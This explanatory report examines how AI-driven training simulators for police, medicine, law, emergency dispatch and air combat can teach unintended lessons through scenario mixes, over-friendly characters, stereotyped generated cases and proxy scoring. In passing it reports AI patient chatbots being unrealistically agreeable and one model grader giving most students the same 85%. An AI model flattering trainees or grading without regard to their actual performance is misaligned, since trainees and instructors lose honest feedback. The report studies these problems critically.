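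Expertise makes people somewhat less likely to follow an AI's mistakes, at least while they are using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infection diagnosis, medical students were the most likely to be misled and doctors with at least eleven years' experience were the least likely. Most trainees are therefore among the people more easily misled.

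But experience may protect people's accuracy without protecting their sense of when to act. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates the two with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an officer must decide whether people are reaching for a weapon. H is the share of real threats the officer identifies, F is the share of harmless people the officer mistakes for threats, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

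d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the officer tells the two apart, and c is the threshold for calling something a threat. An officer with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another with H = 93% and F = 31% has almost the same d′ but a c of about −0.5, and mistakes nearly twice as many harmless people for threats. If half the cases are real threats, their overall accuracy is similar, at 84% and 81%.

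In that study, an AI that recommended answers lowered users' thresholds without changing their performance, and experts were as susceptible as novices. The shift occurred while people were using the AI, so it may not last. If it lasted after training, an accuracy test could easily miss it.

Colleagues might correct a leaning that a trainee picked up from an AI, unless they all trained on the same system. Professionals might also be more careful than volunteers because their decisions have real consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that over-reliance appears to vary with accountability. None of the experiments described here directly tested either possibility.

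Written law should help too, but people who know a rule don't always follow it. Discrimination in hiring is illegal in many countries, yet *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes experiments in which people choosing job candidates mirrored a moderately biased AI's racial preferences almost exactly, though they risked no lawsuit or disciplinary hearing. In the diagnosis task, many people followed the AI even though they had practised a clear rule and could check every picture against it. Rules on force and medical care are often less clear, and professionals may have only seconds to apply them.

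## What does the mix of scenarios teach about when to act?

An AI trainer can change when trainees act, even if it never gives a wrong answer or offers an opinion. The scenario mix, meaning how often each kind of situation and outcome occurs across a programme, may be enough. Suppose a police course recreates fifty real incidents, accurate in every detail, and half of them involve a hidden weapon. Recruits will meet armed people far more often on the course than on patrol.

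Keith Hanson (2026) argues in *Why Realistic Police Training Can Still Produce Predictable Decisions*, published in the police magazine Officer in November, that officers learn more from scenarios than the lesson the instructor has in mind. If the outcomes are predictable, repetition might teach officers to anticipate a threat when they should be assessing the situation. His argument applies to police scenarios in general, but AI could make the problem worse. A generator can produce hundreds of scenarios with the same mix of outcomes, and an instructor who reviews them one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

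### The best cutoff depends on the mix

Signal detection theory, which separates skill from the threshold for acting, explains why the proportions matter. Suppose an officer sees a man's hand move toward his waistband. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that movement is if the man is a threat than if he is harmless. Let p be the share of encounters that involve a real threat. To keep the average cost of mistakes as low as possible, the officer should act when

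likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

A false alarm means acting against a harmless person, and a miss means failing to act against a real threat. The rule compares how bad a false alarm would be, weighted by the chance that the man is harmless, with how bad a miss would be, weighted by the chance that he is a threat. When threats are rare, the officer needs stronger evidence before acting is the better choice.

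Suppose an officer's ability to tell threats from harmless people, d′, is 2, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The best threshold is c = ln(k)/d′, where k is the right-hand side of the rule. When half of all encounters involve a threat, k is 1 and c is 0, so the officer acts against 84% of threats and 16% of harmless people. When one in ten encounters involves a threat, k is 9 and c is about 1.1, so the officer acts against 46% of threats and only about 2% of harmless people.

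An officer who trained on the first mix and kept its cutoff on patrol would therefore act against harmless people about nine times as often as an officer who followed the rule. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 encounters, 100 of which involve a threat.

| Cutoff the officer uses | Harmless people acted against (of 900) | Threats missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Best when half of encounters involve a threat | 143 | 16 |
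| Best when one in ten involves a threat | 16 | 54 |

Few police instructors would accept the second row, because officers using that cutoff would miss more than half the threats. They would be objecting to the assumption that the two errors are equally bad. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as acting against a harmless person, k falls back to 1 and the cutoff from training is right for patrol.

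The mix of scenarios can therefore have the same effect as a value judgement. If one real encounter in ten involves a threat, training recruits on equal numbers of threats and harmless people pushes them toward the same cutoff as telling them that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a hundred does, the implied ratio is 99 to one. An agency might be willing to defend such a ratio, but it may have set the mix without deliberately choosing one.

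Threats are hard to count, but how often police use force gives a rough idea of how rare they are. Hunter Martaindale, a policing researcher at Texas State University, cites survey figures that put the use of force at 1.6% of police contacts with the public.

### How people respond to the frequencies they see

The rule describes an ideal decision-maker, but real people might ignore the proportions in their training. The most direct test of this is in *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (Van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019), in which 103 Dutch medical students practised on 20 chest X-rays, with correct feedback after each. Either 30% or 70% of each student's X-rays were normal, and nobody told them the proportion. Twelve of the X-rays were the same for everybody, so the two mixes differed by only eight. The students also watched a lecture, either before or after practising.

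Everyone then took a test in which 60% of the X-rays were normal. Students who had practised mostly on abnormal X-rays caught about 97% of the abnormal ones, compared with 89% to 90% in the other groups. But they cleared only 53% to 58% of the normal ones, while students who had practised mostly on normal X-rays cleared 65% to 73%. The mix made no significant difference to how often students named the right disease.

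The mix mainly changed the students' threshold. Among those who had the lecture first, skill was similar, as the group averages give a d′ of about 2.1 after the mostly abnormal mix and 1.9 after the mostly normal one. The threshold c was about −0.8 after the mostly abnormal mix and −0.3 after the mostly normal one, so eight X-rays had made students noticeably readier to call a patient ill. But they took the test after a five-minute break, so the study can't show how long the difference would last on a hospital ward.

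Police experiments have manipulated expectations more directly, by changing what officers hear before they arrive. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, the criminologist Paul Taylor tested 306 serving officers in a firearms simulator. Each heard a radio call about a possible trespasser and then faced a man who quickly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers given no further information, 28% shot him, according to a university release, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020). The share was 62% when the dispatcher had added that he appeared to be holding a gun, and 6% when the dispatcher had said he appeared to be talking on a cellphone.

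Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Accurate information made the officers' decisions much better, which Taylor takes as evidence that they were not simply putting their own safety first.

An AI trainer may write the radio call as well as the scene that follows. If every report of a gun in training turns out to be true, recruits get no practice at doubting one. The dispatcher's tone may matter as well as the wording. Ford (2025) reports in *Found in Translation* that a heightened tone can raise officers' stress and sense of urgency, while a monotone may make a threat seem smaller. Choosing a synthetic dispatcher's voice is therefore also a training decision.

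A dispatcher's message concerns a single call, but a scenario mix would have to build up an expectation over many scenarios. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, came closer to that situation by having people make the choice repeatedly. Their 51 police officers and 102 students saw pictures of men holding guns or harmless objects and pressed "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the pictures, a message described the man as armed, which was true 75% of the time. When the message did not mention a weapon, 25% of the men were armed.

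People followed these odds. After an "armed" message, they made mistakes on 20% of unarmed men, up from 15% without the message, and on 16% of armed men, down from 22%.

Johnson and colleagues analysed the choices and reaction times with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. In this model, an expectation could make people start closer to "shoot" or change how they interpret what they see. The "armed" message weakened the evidence people drew from a harmless object, but did not move their starting point toward shooting. A recruit who has learned to expect guns may therefore need more than advice to wait for better evidence, because the expectation can affect how the recruit interprets that evidence.

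A second experiment changed the rewards and penalties. In one block of trials, 102 students gained 25 points for shooting an armed man and lost only 5 for shooting an unarmed one. In another, the rewards favoured holding fire. The students wrongly shot unarmed men 39% of the time in the first block and 21% in the second, while their failures to shoot armed men rose from 19% to 40%. So both parts of the signal detection rule, frequency and consequences, can shift people's decisions in the expected direction.

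A more realistic mix of scenarios may reduce some errors but increase racial bias. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, a student thesis, varied how often guns appeared in the same kind of task. As guns became rarer, people generally made fewer false alarms. But racial bias generally increased, with people shooting armed men faster and more accurately when the men were Black. An agency that reduced the number of armed characters would need to check whether the remaining errors fell more heavily on one group.

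### Practising rare dangers

Instructors have a good reason to exaggerate how often threats occur. If one encounter in a hundred involved a threat, a recruit who worked through twenty scenarios drawn at random would have an 82% chance of meeting no threat, and so of learning nothing about surviving an attack.

Radiology teachers also have to decide how many abnormal cases to show trainees. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so trainees often learn from sets with a much higher proportion of cancers. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* considered this useful, but one said that teachers seldom cover how to read normal cases. In *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) report that more practice on normal cases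 led to more missed fractures, and they put the best mix at 50% to 70% abnormal. Copying the clinic's proportions exactly would therefore be a mistake for some learners.

An inflated mix can also make an exam misleading. Hardy, Flintham and Lewis (2016), in *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, found that radiographers caught 87.1% of abnormalities in a manufactured set of images but 78.5% in a set that matched clinical workload. A school that trained and tested students on the same inflated mix might never notice such a difference in their performance.

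Trainers can give people enough practice with danger without teaching them that it is common, for example by separating practice in responding from practice in deciding. Recruits could repeat the response to an armed attack many times, knowing in advance that the attack is coming. In other sessions they would have to find out whether there was a threat, and usually there would be none. The agency would need a realistic estimate, from its own field records, of how often threats should appear in those sessions.

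Instructors could also tell trainees that a course exaggerates danger. The X-ray students did not know about the mix of cases they were given, so the study does not show whether telling them would have helped. Warnings about biased AI have had uneven results, which is a reason to follow the explanation with a long run of scenarios in which danger is as common as it is on the job. AI makes this cheaper because it can produce uneventful calls without hired actors.

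Better recognition of threats would ease the trade-off. Martaindale found that 20 minutes of practice at identifying weapons cut officers' decision errors to about a third. In signal detection terms, the practice raised d′ without moving the threshold. In medicine, showing students normal images beside diseased ones can offset a tendency to overlook normality, according to *What works in radiology education for medical students*.

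This kind of practice works only if trainees have to look for the threat itself. In *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments during shoot/don't-shoot simulations* (2021), researchers warn that scoring rings and bullet holes can reveal which practice targets are hostile, and recommend putting the same marks on harmless targets. *Contextual cueing during lethal force training* reports that when realistic targets repeat, people, including trained professionals, can remember where the weapon was without assessing the scene.

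An AI trainer that writes a new scene each time would prevent such memorising. But a language model may repeat patterns, such as describing dangerous men as pacing and harmless ones as polite. *Clutter Over Target* (Hanson, 2026) recommends varying the cues, so that a sudden movement sometimes signals danger and sometimes doesn't. Instructors could tell the AI to do this, then count how often each cue preceded an attack.

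### Options the scenario leaves out

A programme also teaches through the ways its scenarios can end. In the picture task, Johnson and colleagues gave people 650 milliseconds to press one of two buttons, "shoot" or "don't shoot". Nobody could step behind a car or ask the man to show his hands. That suits an experiment on split-second choices, but a training programme built the same way would suggest that every encounter is a choice between shooting and not shooting. A ten-minute conversation has the same flaw if the character can only attack or surrender.

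Savage Training Group argues in *Your Tactics Their Laws* (2025) that if an agency thinks officers should sometimes disengage, meaning break contact and leave, the officers need to practise it in realistic scenarios, including with people who are uncooperative but not criminals. Otherwise, the company warns, officers will "continue to know one thing yet do another." Savage sells police training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the idea of a null curriculum.

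Waiting is valuable because it can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, which moving the cutoff cannot do. The officer discussed earlier has a d′ of 2 and works where one encounter in ten involves a threat. If a second look provides independent evidence of the same quality, d′ rises to 2 × √2, or about 2.8. If both mistakes are equally bad, the officer would then act against 74% of threats instead of 46%, and against 1.4% of harmless people instead of 1.8%.

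In practice, a second look usually repeats some of what the first revealed, so the gain would be smaller. Waiting can also be dangerous. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time, but accepts that this isn't always possible. Recruits can learn to tell when to wait only if some scenarios reward waiting and others punish it.

The same gap could appear in medicine if a virtual patient's case always ended when the student named a disease and prescribed a drug. The student could not arrange to see the patient again tomorrow, call a senior colleague or decide that no treatment was needed. A military scenario might only let a trainee attack or lose the target, with no way to withdraw or ask for the target to be identified again.

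AI trainers could handle this better than older simulators, because a filmed scenario has only the branches its producers recorded, whereas a language model can respond to a request nobody planned for. The request also has to have some effect in the scenario. If a recruit asks for a mental health specialist and the software always replies that none is available, the recruit will soon stop asking. If one always arrives within seconds, the recruit learns to rely on help that may not exist at three in the morning. The character's reaction to being left alone for a while also matters, and that depends on how the AI plays people.

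### Which patients have which disease

The mix of scenarios includes who appears in each role. A school that generates hundreds of virtual patients with the same illness also teaches students who gets that illness, even if each patient is medically accurate.

In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it to write typical cases of various diseases and compared the patients' demographics with US data on who has each disease. GPT-4 exaggerated real differences between groups. For example, almost all its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common among Black Americans, were Black. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results don't show whether a school's current model exaggerates as much, or at all.

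Such exaggeration can distort what students infer. Suppose a group makes up 15% of the population and 40% of the people with a disease, so its members are nearly four times as likely as everyone else to have it. If 95% of the generated patients came from that group, a student who took the cases as representative would conclude that its members were more than 100 times as likely to have the disease. By the signal detection rule, the student would be too quick to diagnose it in that group and too slow in everyone else.

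No study appears to have measured whether students draw such conclusions from generated cases. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, in which seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers made people more likely to pick white men for the role. Medical students also learn the real frequencies from textbooks and patients, which may protect them from this effect. But if the prompt for a virtual patient leaves out race or sex, the patient's race or sex depends on the model's defaults. A builder can avoid this by drawing each patient's characteristics from real data before asking the model to write the case.

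Characters in police training raise the same problem. Axon's test changed only a character's stated race. This is a useful check on how the software plays a given character, but it would not detect that most of the armed characters in a set of scenarios were Black.

### Generated battles and missing civilians

The US Air Force trains fighter crews against simulated aircraft, and experts can spend hundreds of hours preparing a large scenario. *Generative AI Models, Agents and Tools for Multimodal Training Scenario Generation* (Dupree, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) describes ForceGen, a system meant to cut that time to minutes. It draws on 11,237 files from an Air Force training centre, mostly spreadsheets and slides, covering tactics, mission planning and briefings for earlier exercises.

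ForceGen extracts details from the text, images and simulator code. When a planner asks for a scenario, the system searches for related material, ranks the results and filters them by compliance with military doctrine. A language model uses what remains to write a simulator file that specifies the aircraft, their weapons and their starting positions. The scenario then goes through automated checks and review by human experts before crews use it.

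Because the real files are sensitive, Dupree and colleagues demonstrated the extraction step on an AI-generated battle map. The system identified two friendly jets, an enemy jet, a radar plane, a "kill zone" where the jets might fight, radar coverage, communication links and a compass, but no civilians.

We can't tell from one artificial map of an air battle whether civilians appear in the Air Force's files. The planning images can include no-fly zones, so some limits on action may carry over into the generated scenarios. But ForceGen builds new scenarios from old ones, and its image analysis filters out whatever seems irrelevant to the mission. If earlier planners left out airliners and villages, the new scenarios probably would too. Dupree and colleagues want units to be able to refresh their scenarios every day, which would repeat any such omission in far more exercises than human planners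 could write.

Leaving civilians out of training is the extreme case of the base-rate problem. If every unidentified contact is hostile, p is 1 and the right-hand side of the signal detection rule is zero. Any evidence then justifies an attack, and trainees gain nothing by checking whom they are aiming at. The law of war's principle of distinction requires that check, because it allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. After a hundred such simulated missions, a pilot could know the principle perfectly without ever having had to apply it in training.

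Some exercises have little need for civilians, such as a drill in manoeuvring against one known enemy jet. Others could include them with little extra work, since a generator can add an airliner with a faulty radio as easily as another fighter. Operation Sluss-Tiller already includes AI-written civilians because its instructors asked for them.

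## What do simulated patients and suspects teach about people?

When trainees practice with a simulated character, such as a frightened man or a cancer patient, the character's reactions teach them what such people are like and what works on them. An actor draws on a lifetime of dealing with people, whereas an AI character's reactions come from a general-purpose model, a prompt and any rules the builders have added. The rules in the AI trainer that police in Fort Worth, Texas, are testing include lists of phrases.

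### The Fort Worth trainer

Engineers at the University of Texas at Arlington built the system from the Fort Worth police department's teaching materials and transcripts, with money from the US Department of Justice. An officer talks aloud to a character in a crisis, such as a person considering suicide.

Google's speech-to-text software transcribes what the officer says. The system uses the transcript to find the most relevant passages in background material that experts wrote for the scenario, and adds them to a language model's prompt. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, helps keep the character's story consistent. The model (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in the version the team tested in 2025) then writes the reply.

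A separate part of the software keeps a score of the character's emotions, such as agitation, fear and calm. The experts who write a scenario also list "success" phrases, which express empathy or validation, and "failure" phrases, which are confrontational or dismissive. A success phrase in the transcript raises the score and a failure phrase lowers it. The score sets the pitch and speed of the synthetic voice, so the character sounds calmer or more distressed.

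In the 2025 pilot, three serving officers, who averaged 19 years in the job, each had one conversation with a character. They rated the logic of its replies at 6.7 out of 7 and its responsiveness to de-escalation at 5.3. Only two replies in the three conversations followed a success phrase, and both were positive in tone. No failure phrase led to a clear reply. Of the 24 replies that followed no listed phrase, 18 were positive and 6 were negative.

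The pilot can't show that the phrases shift the character's emotions, although the developers took the two positive replies as support for that idea. If three-quarters of replies are positive anyway, two replies picked at random will both be positive 56% of the time. The 75% is more interesting because it suggests the character is fairly pleasant by default, though three experienced officers may have calmed the character with good questions that weren't on the list.

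A system built this way could teach recruits that set phrases calm people. Suppose a character says his brother has just died, and a recruit answers "I understand how you feel" before asking for his date of birth for the third time. If the phrase is on the list, the character's voice softens. Another recruit asks what the brother was like. If nobody thought to list that question, the score doesn't change, although the language model may still write a warm reply. After many sessions, recruits might learn to work in the listed phrases, much as Hafferty's medical student kept to the checklist while the patient teared up.

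The other possible lesson is that people are easy to calm. Recruits who believe this may be more willing to talk, which most agencies would welcome. But they may give up too soon when a real person stays angry, and see the anger as defiance or a threat. Nobody has tested whether the Fort Worth trainer teaches either lesson. The pilot recorded officers' opinions and the character's replies, but not what the officers came to believe about people in crisis.

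The university has since described the system in more human terms. Agor (2026) writes in *UTA develops AI tutor that teaches, not tells* that the AI "can tell when an officer is being kind and listening" and steers the conversation accordingly. Agor also claims it can tell when an officer fails to connect or follows up on something the person wants to talk about. The software may have improved since the pilot, and a language model can respond to much more than listed phrases. But Agor doesn't explain how the system recognises kindness, and the pilot did not test whether it could. A recruit who believes the description will think that they were kind whenever the AI's voice softens.

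Other designs depend less on particular words. The University of Kentucky (2025) describes a virtual-reality police trainer in which a planning algorithm chooses what the characters do, sometimes looking 20 steps ahead. Its developer, Stephen Ware, says that officers who break best practices will see the consequences. This connects a character's behaviour to the whole encounter, but somebody still has to define best practice. And if every lapse in training has a visible consequence, officers may assume they handled a real call well because it ended well.

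### Friendly patients

Medical students have also met AI patients who seemed too nice. In *Training Empathetic Communication Skills in Medical Students With a Role-Prompted GPT-4o Chatbot* (Müller, Lemberg and colleagues, 2026), 162 students at the Charité hospital in Berlin each practised one difficult conversation with an AI patient. Depending on their year, they discussed treatment for diabetes, encouraged a woman with lung disease to change her habits, took a sexual history or told a man he had lung cancer. Their average rating of their own preparedness rose from 5.9 out of 10 before the conversation to 6.8 afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may have come from thinking about the topic for 20 minutes.

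Some students commented that the patient was unrealistically friendly. Of the four conversations, only the one with the woman with lung disease did not significantly improve students' ratings. It called for motivational interviewing, a technique for helping people find their own reasons to change. Müller and colleagues think the technique may be hard to learn in one session. But they add that real patients in this situation are often ambivalent and resistant, which a fundamentally supportive chatbot may struggle to portray.

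The same model also graded the students, and it gave 92 of the 162 a grade of exactly 85%. A student who handled the conversation badly might therefore see little sign of this in either the patient's responses or the grade.

A trial at the University of St Andrews tested whether practising with an AI patient improves students' exam results. Wang, Duggal and colleagues randomly assigned 50 medical students to the usual communication course or to the same course plus a chatbot patient called SimPatient (*Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, 2026). They asked the 22 students in the AI group to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more during the last three months of the year. Examiners scored both groups in the school's objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of timed stations.

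The AI group's communication scores rose by 11 points from the previous year's exam, and the other group's rose by six. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was so small that its results are compatible with anything from a 14-point disadvantage to a 22-point advantage for the AI group.

SimPatient's prompt included an instruction to be "reluctant to volunteer information", so students had to ask good questions, but they had less opportunity to deal with strong or shifting emotions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot responded appropriately but captured little of the vulnerability and unpredictability of real patients, and that students may have found the practice easy and succeeded early. The researchers suggest this might be why the AI group did not improve significantly more.

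Software rated the tone of 6,120 comments from these conversations, classing 54% as positive and 38% as negative. Wang and colleagues warn against interpreting these results as emotional warmth. The tool counts words such as "pain" as negative and courtesies such as "thank you, doctor" as positive, and most of the positive comments came from the AI. The Fort Worth developers used the same tool, so their 75% may also partly reflect politeness.

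The largest comparison of AI patients with human actors slightly favoured the actors. Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, studied 378 medical students at two English universities who were due to train with both. Students' ratings of their own communication skills rose by 1.50 points on a ten-point scale after the session with actors and by 1.14 after the session with AI patients. They were also more satisfied with the actors, giving them 9.2 points compared with 8.1 for the AI patients.

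The actors may not be the only reason their students did better. Their three-hour sessions also included a tutor and feedback from classmates, while the other students used the AI by themselves for less than two hours on average. The students were beginners practising how to take a medical history, so the trial doesn't show how AI patients compare with actors when the patient is furious or grieving. An overly friendly character could mislead students most in those cases.

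All these characters ran on models that are now old. Newer models can probably play difficult people more convincingly, but a builder still has to tell the model to be difficult and check that it stays that way after the first few replies.

### Testing whether a character gives in too easily

A recruit learns that words make no difference if a simulated suspect always calms down or always attacks, whatever the recruit says. A useful character has to respond to good technique without giving in to everything.

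Researchers at Stanford University have tried to test for this in legal training with WitnessSim, which simulates witnesses in depositions, where lawyers question people under oath before a trial. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) warn that practising against an unrealistically compliant character "may teach the wrong lessons". A rigid character, or one whose behaviour never changes, could do the same.

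WitnessSim describes each witness with six numbers: composure, knowledge, agreeableness, verbosity, rigidity and performance. After every question, it calculates

stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity of the topic + 0.2 (if the question is leading)

and uses the result to help update the six numbers, which then shape the model's next answer. Pressure depends on how many adversarial words and phrases the question contains, so WitnessSim relies on a list too. But each witness also has a baseline personality, and the numbers drift back toward it when the pressure eases. A combative witness is therefore likely to stay combative.

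Vetticaden and colleagues tested simulated versions of witnesses from 300 real transcripts. When a questioner pushed cooperative witnesses to accept personal blame, 297 of the 300 protected themselves without breaking character. None accepted all five in a series of increasingly accusatory claims, although 27% resisted sooner than the designers had intended. Hostile witnesses eventually gave usable answers in 97.7% of tests, and nearly all of those answers still sounded hostile.

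Police recruits could benefit from characters like the hostile witnesses. A simulated man might put down a bottle when asked but keep swearing at the officer, and recruits would learn that a person can cooperate without being polite. But the 97.7% success rate is very high. If the right questions work on far fewer hostile witnesses in real life, lawyers who train with WitnessSim could become overconfident in their technique.

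The simulated witnesses' emotions were also smoother and varied less over a whole deposition than those of real witnesses. This would be hard to notice in a short excerpt. Three lawyers compared four-answer excerpts without knowing which were real, and two of them did not consistently find the real ones more plausible. The third, who had worked on deposition simulators, chose the real testimony in 45 of 50 cases. An agency that approves a character after reading a few good replies could miss the same problem. Vetticaden and colleagues did not measure what lawyers learn from WitnessSim, so the worry about "wrong lessons" is plausible but untested.

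### More practice, with less at stake

An imperfect AI character may still be better than the alternative, because many trainees get very little practice. In Tyrrell and colleagues' trial, each student carried out one consultation during the three-hour session with actors and watched classmates do the rest. The AI session allowed up to nine consultations, with three attempts at each patient. It also cost £33 per student, compared with £62 for the session with actors.

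Students can repeat a simulated conversation to see what happens if they try a different approach. They can tell an AI patient bluntly that she is dying, see how badly she takes it and start again, without hurting anyone or embarrassing themselves in front of a class. Trainees who are less afraid of failing may also attempt hard conversations they would otherwise avoid.

Some of this practice carries over to conversations with people. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 51 students and clinicians to one of two half-hour exercises. One group talked to SOPHIE, an AI patient with incurable lung cancer, and received automated feedback. The other read about the same skills. Before and after the exercise, everyone spoke with a human actor playing a cancer patient. The actors scored the conversations,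 and so did four raters who watched the videos without knowing who had trained with the AI.

The SOPHIE group improved more than the other group in showing empathy, being explicit about the illness and helping patients take part in decisions. Their overall advantage was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The trial shows that an AI patient can be useful without always being cheerful. SOPHIE's builders used real conversations about serious illness to design its dialogue, and its face can show anger, sadness and fear. Since the other group had no practice between the two conversations, the trial doesn't show that SOPHIE is as good as an actor, or that the feedback mattered less than the character.

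AI characters can also treat trainees more consistently than actors, who get tired and may warm to one student more than another. SimPatient's developers used the same model and prompt for every student throughout the trial, though the replies still depended on what each student typed.

### Characters with different backgrounds

Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* that role-plays with actors are hard to arrange when they involve foreign languages, children or subjects as distressing as domestic violence. An AI can play a wider range of people, but somebody has to specify how those people differ.

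The simulator that Elhilali and colleagues developed in Switzerland turns a patient's traits into instructions for the model. An anxious patient often seeks reassurance, and a stoic one plays down symptoms. Patients with low health literacy, who have trouble understanding medical information, use everyday language and make occasional grammatical errors.

Each instruction is plausible on its own, but after dozens of such patients, a student might start to judge how much patients understand by their grammar. Real patients can make grammatical errors and understand everything, or speak fluently, nod and leave without knowing how to take their tablets.

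The simulator also portrayed uncertainty and memory lapses poorly. In police training, a recruit who is used to characters with perfect recall could mistake a real witness's forgetfulness for lying. Nobody has yet shown that simulated characters have either effect.

Models can add stereotypes that nobody asked for. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated Zack and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on two newer models, OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, generating 36,000 cases across 18 conditions. Black people's share of the patients exceeded the real US figure by a median of 44 percentage points for o3-mini and 31 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 15 for GPT-4. Women's share was too low by a median of 27 points for o3-mini and 23 for DeepSeek-R1.

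Both newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Docking and colleagues found remarks that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. They suggest the extra reasoning may strengthen stereotypes by bringing them up explicitly. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Stereotypes can also affect characters' jobs and speech. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of AI-written teaching cases, describes studies that found stereotyped links between personal traits and occupations, and oversimplified portrayals of cultures. It also cites evidence that explicitly asking for diversity may help. *Digital Standardized Patients*, a framework for AI patients in medical education, warns that models may stereotype patients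 from particular regions, age groups or educational backgrounds. It adds that students may pick up inappropriate ways of communicating if the replies are too formulaic.

Sim911, a training system in Nashville, Tennessee, tries to avoid this by drawing on real people's words. It plays callers for trainees learning to answer emergency calls. In *Sim911*, Chen, Chason and colleagues found that only four of 33 conventional training scenarios focused on vulnerable callers. They then labelled 11,841 recorded calls by incident and caller. The system covers 57 types of incident and 14 caller labels, such as "unhoused" and "non-native speaker". Once someone chooses labels for a scenario, it retrieves past calls with those labels and gives them to the language model as examples.

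Chen and colleagues checked the results with a text classifier, an AI model that assigned labels to each simulated caller. The table shows how often the labels were correct for Sim911 and for GPT-4o without the added components.

| Caller label | Sim911 | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 86% | 62% |
| Non-native speaker | 84% | 69% |
| Low-income housing | 78% | 44% |
| Unhoused | 74% | 51% |

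Sim911 clearly follows its labels better. But characters score well on this test when they are easy to recognise, as stereotypes are, and a real caller from low-income housing may sound like anyone else. Chen and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, in which the simulated callers' language resembled that of real callers with the same label more than that of other callers.

Even the real examples could mislead trainees. The team inferred some labels from clues in the recordings, so a caller with depression who sounded composed, or a homeless caller who never mentioned being homeless, would probably not have been labelled. Trainees who practise only with callers whose difficulties are audible may come to think they can always hear who is vulnerable. Nine of the ten people in a user study thought Sim911 was at least as good as human-led training, but all ten worked or trained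 at the Nashville emergency centre. They could judge whether the simulated callers matched their experience, but they too may have failed to notice vulnerable callers who gave no audible sign.

It would be harder to learn a stereotype from characters who share a label but behave differently. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built simulated mental health patients around networks of linked thoughts, feelings and behaviours. For instance, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about personal problems, and the resulting isolation might make the anxiety worse. The system hides different links at the start of each conversation, so the same short description can produce quite different behaviour. Its patients varied more than those of three earlier simulators.

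Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients from all four systems and rated SimAI's as the most authentic. Li and colleagues caution that these ratings don't show that practising with SimAI's patients improves work with real ones. The raters also gave SimAI 3.9 out of 5 for staying in role, compared with 4.5 for the best of the earlier simulators. Li and colleagues think some raters may have mistaken plausible variation for inconsistency. If so, a school that has experts choose characters for their consistency could end up using the most stereotyped ones.

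## What happens when scores stand in for competence?

Trainees learn from a simulated patient's reactions and from the score they see afterward. Nobody can measure competence directly, so an AI trainer has to score a proxy measure, something easier to record that usually goes with competence, such as how hard a surgeon presses or how many calming phrases an officer uses. For Hafferty's medical student, completing the checklist was a proxy for a good interview.

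The clearest measured case of students learning more from a proxy than its designers intended comes from brain surgery training. It concerns students' hand movements rather than their attitudes to patients, but how fast to operate when speed endangers healthy tissue depends partly on a norm about what a good operation looks like. Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, which builds AI tutors (its name for AI trainers that score and coach) and runs the trials that evaluate them.

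### Four measures out of 270

McGill's Virtual Operative Assistant teaches medical students to remove a simulated brain tumour. The student holds an aspirator, which sucks away tissue, in the dominant hand and forceps in the other. Fifty times a second, the simulator records 54 variables, such as the size of the tumour and the position of each instrument. From these, the researchers calculated 270 measures of performance.

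To decide which measures to teach, the researchers used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates two groups, in this case experienced surgeons and novices. Its results, along with some advice from experts, led to four learning objectives: the rate of bleeding, the maximum force on the forceps, the acceleration of the forceps and the distance between the tips of the two instruments.

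After each attempt, the software classified the student as expert or novice on these measures and gave audiovisual instruction on any where the student fell short. Students had to reach expert level on bleeding and force, the two safety measures, before moving on to the two movement measures.

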